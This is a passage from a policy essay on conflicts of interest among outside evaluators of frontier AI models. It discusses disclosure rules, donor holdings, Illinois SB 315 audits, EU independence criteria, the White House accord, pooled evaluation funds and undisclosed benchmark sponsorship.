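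Disclosure is a sensible rule for a small stake with no special rights, if the evaluator states the stake's size and whether the investor has a board seat. Standards should forbid control by a competitor, because readers who know about it can suspect that the evaluator has been too harsh but cannot work out what a neutral evaluator would have found. The Forum's letter says that leading AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators, so the Forum could copy that condition into AEF-1. It would also have to say whether a minority investor counts as an owner.

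Medical guideline panels use a compromise for individuals with conflicts of interest. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, a panellist with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. A benchmark evaluator could similarly let someone with shares in one developer write tasks, but not decide how to score them or which results to publish. On a leaderboard, this restriction would have to cover every model, because lowering a rival's score has the same effect on the ranking as raising the favoured company's.

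### Family and friends

AEF-1 covers shares held directly by a spouse, partner or dependant. Bak-Coleman objects that it is too lenient about other relatives, friends and colleagues. In his example, an evaluator avoids the rule by giving his shares to his sister.

Staff could report to their employer, in confidence, any ties to a developer that they know their relatives or close friends have. The evaluator could then publish a sentence such as "One member of the team has a sibling who owns shares in the developer" and explain what that member worked on. This is better than full public disclosure, because relatives have not agreed to have their investments published and staff may not know what a sibling or close friend owns. Transluce's internal reporting rule could work this way, because it covers potential conflicts in general and only the automatic exclusion is limited to the household.

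Evaluators should forbid staff from giving shares away to get around a rule. They could treat shares that a staff member transferred to a relative or friend in the past four years as still belonging to the staff member. Having a close relative who works on the model being tested is also a reason to move a staff member to another project, since the result could affect the relative's career.

### The next invitation

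Disclosure helps least with evaluators' hope of future access, which Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 cannot address. Almost every evaluator of unreleased models hopes to be invited back, so a statement saying so would be true of most reports and would not help readers tell a timid evaluator from a brave one.

The duty to protect evaluators from pressure to write favorable reports has to fall on the developer, which controls access to its models. Before the first assessment begins, the developer could promise an evaluator access to its next three models. It could not then respond to a harsh first report by denying the evaluator the next two assessments, although the pressure would return as the agreement neared its end. Renewing the agreement a year early, before the evaluator has drafted its next report, would reduce this problem. Banning evaluators from assessing the same company twice would not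 help much, because they would lose the experience that makes later assessments better and might still want to impress other companies.

The Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliation, but it mentions only lawsuits and loss of funding, not loss of access. Requiring a minimum period of access in AEF-1 would make the standard harder for companies to accept, but it would protect evaluators from the retaliation they are most vulnerable to.

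### Donors' holdings

Bak-Coleman's last criticism is that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Philanthropic funding for AI safety may soon grow much larger. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. Stan estimates the next wave of such funding at $40 billion a year, but it depends on two AI companies going public. An evaluator hoping for some of that money could have a reason to avoid alarming investors, even if no donor had ever mentioned its work.

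Transluce disclosed that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic's employees, so readers can compare that share with limits in other fields. It is more than double the usual limit for income from a single client. The comparison isn't exact, because the donations were unrestricted and a group of employees may be less able than one client to threaten an evaluator. But the donors may all own shares in the same company. Readers also can't tell from the percentage how much of the money came from the largest donor.

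Evaluators could close most of this gap by naming every donor who provides more than, say, 5% of their income and asking those donors whether they have large holdings in AI companies. Evaluators would not need to publish the exact value of the holdings. "Our largest donor provides 20% of our income and owns more than $10 million of shares in a company we evaluate" would be enough. Donors who wanted to keep their holdings private could give less or support something else.

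Under a complete ban on donors with AI shares, Transluce might have had to replace more than a third of its 2025 revenue, and some evaluators might turn to AI companies for money. But a donor with a large stake should not sit on the evaluator's board, help choose what it tests or be able to cancel a grant during an assessment. When evaluators name their donors, readers can also see whether the same person paid for two assessments that agree.

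## Laws and proposals on who selects and pays evaluators

AEF-1 and the letter on embedded evaluators bind only organisations that choose to follow them. Illinois, the European Union and the White House have each made rules or agreements about outside evaluation of the most advanced models:

| | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Office proposal | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with audits from 2028 | Draft criteria for evaluators under the AI Act | Voluntary |
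| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The Commission's summary does not specify | The developer |
| What would disqualify an evaluator | A financial interest in the developer, or the reverse | Evaluators should be free of the developer's influence | Not defined |
| What the public receives | A summary and a redacted report | The summary does not specify | No reported duty to publish |
| Confidentiality agreements | Allowed | Not mentioned in the summary | Not mentioned in reported terms |

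### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, requires certain AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they have met the Act's safety requirements. This rule applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Illinois House passed the bill, SB 315, by 110 votes to none in May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

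The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which cannot depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, but the Act does not define "financial interest". An auditing firm with shares in the developer would clearly be disqualified. The Act does not expressly ban individual auditors from owning shares, and only requires the report to list their conflicts of interest. It sets no limit on how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer, and has no specific rule about past jobs, job offers or investments by competitors.

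A developer can also replace a strict auditor the following year. An auditor that charges $2 million a year and hopes to stay for five years has $8 million of future fees at stake when it writes its first report.

The auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and impose "confidentiality requirements". The Act does not limit how long these requirements last or give the auditor a right to discuss the audit afterwards. However, the auditor's report must cover the developer's compliance and internal controls, any material failures, the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. A confidentiality agreement presumably could not stop the auditor from including this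 information.

The developer publishes the report and a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It doesn't have to state whether the auditor's conclusions depend on the redacted material, which METR did state in its redaction summaries. An auditor could negotiate the right to add a sentence about this after seeing the redactions.

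The wording of the confidentiality agreement could determine whether some embarrassing facts become public. The Illinois General Assembly let developers use confidentiality requirements to protect both trade secrets and "confidential business information", but did not make the latter a ground for redaction. A poor result in a staff safety survey, for example, might be confidential without being a trade secret. The developer might have to publish the result if the auditor included it in the report, but a cautious auditor might leave it out for fear of breaching the agreement.

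State officials may not see the full report either, because the Act entitles the state's emergency management agency and attorney general only to a redacted copy. They might obtain the full text another way, since the Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests. The Act bars developers from using contracts to silence certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, but it does not expressly protect outside auditors.

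Only the attorney general can sue over a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, and the largest developers earn far more. The fine alone might not persuade a developer to publish a damaging audit, though news of a refusal could hurt it more than the fine.

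### European criteria for independence

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm. A Code of Practice gives more detail, including situations in which independent assessments are required, as Koivula and Tlaie note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025).

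The EU's AI Office, which checks whether developers comply, is deciding which evaluators are acceptable. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a report on the discussion in October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, including freedom from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". This could be stricter than the Illinois rule, because an evaluator can depend on a developer's fees even if neither owns part of the other.

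If the Office simply added the scores, an evaluator with nine out of ten for expertise and three for independence would tie with one that scored six on both. A minimum score for independence would prevent expertise from making up for a serious conflict of interest. The experts at the workshop suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and managerial independence, and the Office may still change its views.

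Developers have the duty to assess risks, so they will presumably choose and pay most evaluators. The Office would then have to decide when an ordinary fee becomes financial influence. It could also treat a developer's veto over publication as operational influence, which would give evaluators a reason to reject such a veto in a confidentiality agreement.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed a two-page accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee the system.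 The auditor reports to that committee. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring the firm that designed its controls, just as it could by hiring a firm with no other ties to it.

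In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but they did not agree on when the auditors should finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so a company may choose its auditor before anyone knows what the auditor will check. If the auditor helped write those standards in January, it would later be assessing its own advice.

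Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the companies "will aim" to meet the deadlines and face no clear penalty if they miss them. The deadlines still give evaluators some bargaining power. An evaluator that a company approaches this month could ask for a contract that defines independence and includes a right to publish.

### A pooled fund, step by step

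Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it and overlooked signs of fraud. As a more successful precedent, they describe an association that more than 20 business owners founded to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. It grew into the safety inspection organisations known as TÜV.

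The following example of how the fund might work uses Osterly and Wrenfield, the developer and evaluator invented earlier. Its sums and time limits are also invented, except for the 0.05% contribution, which Koivula and Tlaie suggest.

1. Osterly and three larger developers report their capital spending on general-purpose AI, such as data centres. Osterly spent $20 billion and pays in 0.05% of that, or $10 million. The others spent $40 billion, $60 billion and $80 billion, so they pay $20 million, $30 million and $40 million. The fund now has $100 million.
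2. An independent nonprofit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It reviews evaluators' security and their experience of testing AI systems, and approves Wrenfield and 11 others.
3. The nonprofit decides to have Osterly's next model assessed. It sets a fee of $800,000 and assigns the work to Wrenfield.
4. Osterly lets Wrenfield test the model in a secure environment that protects its trade secrets. If a manager presses Wrenfield to drop a test, Wrenfield can report this through a protected channel. The fund can penalise Osterly for retaliating.
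5. A second evaluator checks the work, and the nonprofit pays Wrenfield whatever the result.
6. After three years, the nonprofit assigns Osterly to a different evaluator.

Osterly pays the same $10 million whether Wrenfield's report is favorable or critical. The nonprofit gives Wrenfield its next assignment, so Wrenfield has less reason to please Osterly. This separation of payment from selection resembles the central fund in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

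Koivula and Tlaie's plan does not cover confidentiality agreements or who would publish the report. They want to protect companies' intellectual property and to develop transparency standards later. The fund could use the same agreement for all assessments, with a fixed review period and no veto. A developer then couldn't look for an evaluator willing to accept worse terms.

### The federal clearinghouse

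The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign accredited auditors to AI companies that opt in. The companies would pay fees to support the group of auditors. The clearinghouse would also oversee the auditing firms and help new ones enter the market.

The federation wants private auditors to do the testing because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. It compares the arrangement to financial audits of public companies, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors.

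Developers could decline to join either the fund or the clearinghouse. Illinois requires developers to undergo audits but lets them choose the auditor. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring an annual audit and having a neutral body choose the auditor. Illinois already lets developers follow a designated federal rule instead of the state's own if the federal rule's audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent. A federal clearinghouse could fit into that system if Congress made participation compulsory.

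### What accreditation can and cannot fix

Accreditation means that a recognised body checks whether an evaluator is competent and follows rules on independence. It would give meaning to the phrase "independent external auditor", which the accord does not define. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the auditors' work. Desai also wants reports to state what the auditor left out, because customers may mistake a favourable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system.

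The article discloses that Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. If governments or customers demanded accreditation, firms like Schellman would gain business, and small nonprofits that couldn't afford the process might lose it. Desai's criticism of the accord is still correct, but this financial interest is a reason for more caution about the proposed remedy. An accreditation body could reduce the problem by charging small evaluators less and keeping established firms from controlling its board.

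A licence also does little to protect an evaluator from a client's pressure, as the misreporting by Gujarat's licensed auditors showed. Accreditation would be more useful as a requirement for joining a pool of evaluators than as a replacement for the pool.

Accreditors would also need reliable methods to judge evaluators against. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. An accredited firm could therefore follow its procedures and still use a poor test. Koivula and Tlaie would let the list of approved methods change as the technology does.

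### Control of the central body

When a developer influences one evaluator, it may distort one report. If it influenced the body that assigns evaluators, it could distort many.

Large contributors could put pressure on the fund. In the example, one developer supplies 40% of the money, well above the usual limits on an auditor's income from one client. Even if six developers paid equally, each would supply about 17%. If companies committed their contributions several years in advance, it would be harder for them to threaten to leave after a bad report.

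Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, to recruit the founding members and provide the first money. An independent nonprofit would then administer the fund. Keeping administration separate from the Forum matters more now that the Forum also handles communication between the White House task force and the six companies, as Faisal reports.

The clearinghouse would face political pressure instead. The Federation of American Scientists worries about partisan influence on agencies, but its proposal would give a federal body power over auditors. Officials could favour a company by assigning it a lenient auditor, or punish a critical auditor by withdrawing its accreditation.

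Random assignment from a public list would leave less room for either kind of influence. Suppose two of 12 approved evaluators are lenient. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can hire a lenient one every time, but with a random draw its chance of getting one is one in six. If the body draws two evaluators for separate reports, the chance that both are lenient is one in 66. Someone would still have to decide who belongs on the list, so the body should publish its reasons for admitting or removing an evaluator.

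### A shortage of qualified evaluators

Using two evaluators per model is expensive, and there may not be enough qualified evaluators. The AI Office selected 20 organisations for its workshop, partly for their experience in evaluating advanced models. Others exist, but suppose that only 20 qualify and that they divide equally among four specialities, leaving five for each kind of test. If two of the five have ties to the developer and a rotation rule excludes another, the body that selects evaluators has only two to choose from.

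Combining teams is better than relaxing the conflict rules, which would be the quickest solution but would defeat the purpose of a neutral body. The Illinois General Assembly allows auditors to bring in outside technical experts, so an accounting firm could examine a developer's records while specialists tested its models. Desai argues that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

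Stable funding should also attract new evaluators, though not immediately. The fund could begin with a few important assessments and add more as the number of qualified evaluators grows. In the meantime, it should disclose when a shortage of evaluators has forced it to use one with a conflict of interest.

### Developers that refuse access

Some developers might give deep access to an evaluator they trust but not to a stranger assigned by a central body. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic, for example, came from a voluntary agreement. If every evaluator had to go through the fund, the public might get reports that are more independent but based on less evidence.

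A developer should be able to object to an assigned evaluator for a specific reason, such as the evaluator's ties to a competitor. The body assigning evaluators would decide whether the reason was good enough and publish how many objections each developer made. Voluntary evaluations could continue alongside the assigned ones.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers might encourage developers to join by charging less for well-assessed systems. The saving would have to be large. If an insurer took 10% off a $40 million premium, Osterly would save $4 million but still pay $10 million into the fund. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that the global scale of some AI risks makes them hard to insure, and argue that developers also need clear legal liability for harm.

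Compulsory access is more dependable because Illinois developers will have to show auditors what they need, even if they dislike the auditor. However, a developer could cite the annual audit as a reason to refuse deeper voluntary evaluations, especially if the audit only checked whether the developer had followed its own procedures.

### Benchmarks that nobody audits

None of these rules would clearly have required anyone to reveal OpenAI's role in FrontierMath. The Illinois audits cover safety requirements and catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident, involving certain dangerous uses or failures, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. European evaluators will examine systemic risks, and the White House accord concerns developers' safety controls. A developer could pass all three kinds of assessment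 while secretly paying for a mathematics benchmark, holding the solutions and advertising its own score on the benchmark.

Illinois requires large developers to summarise the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model's catastrophic risks. A benchmark builder might not count as an outside evaluator. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that the boundary between developing and conducting an evaluation is sometimes blurred. A rule that covers only the people who run a test can miss those who wrote it. An independent auditor might also rely on a benchmark that the developer had commissioned.

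A short disclosure rule would cover these cases without another audit:

> A developer that publishes a benchmark score shall state beside it whether the developer helped pay for the benchmark and which tasks and solutions it could see before the test. No contract may prevent an evaluator from disclosing these facts once the score is public.

The rule would let the tasks stay secret and let a developer hide its sponsorship until it used the benchmark in public. A developer could still pay for a benchmark and never publish a score, so evaluators would need an end date for secrecy in their contracts.

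A pooled fund could also commission benchmarks itself. The fund would own the tasks, no developer would see the solutions, and benchmark contributors would know from the start where the money came from. A benchmark that cost $600,000, the amount Osterly offered Wrenfield, would use 0.6% of the $100 million fund.
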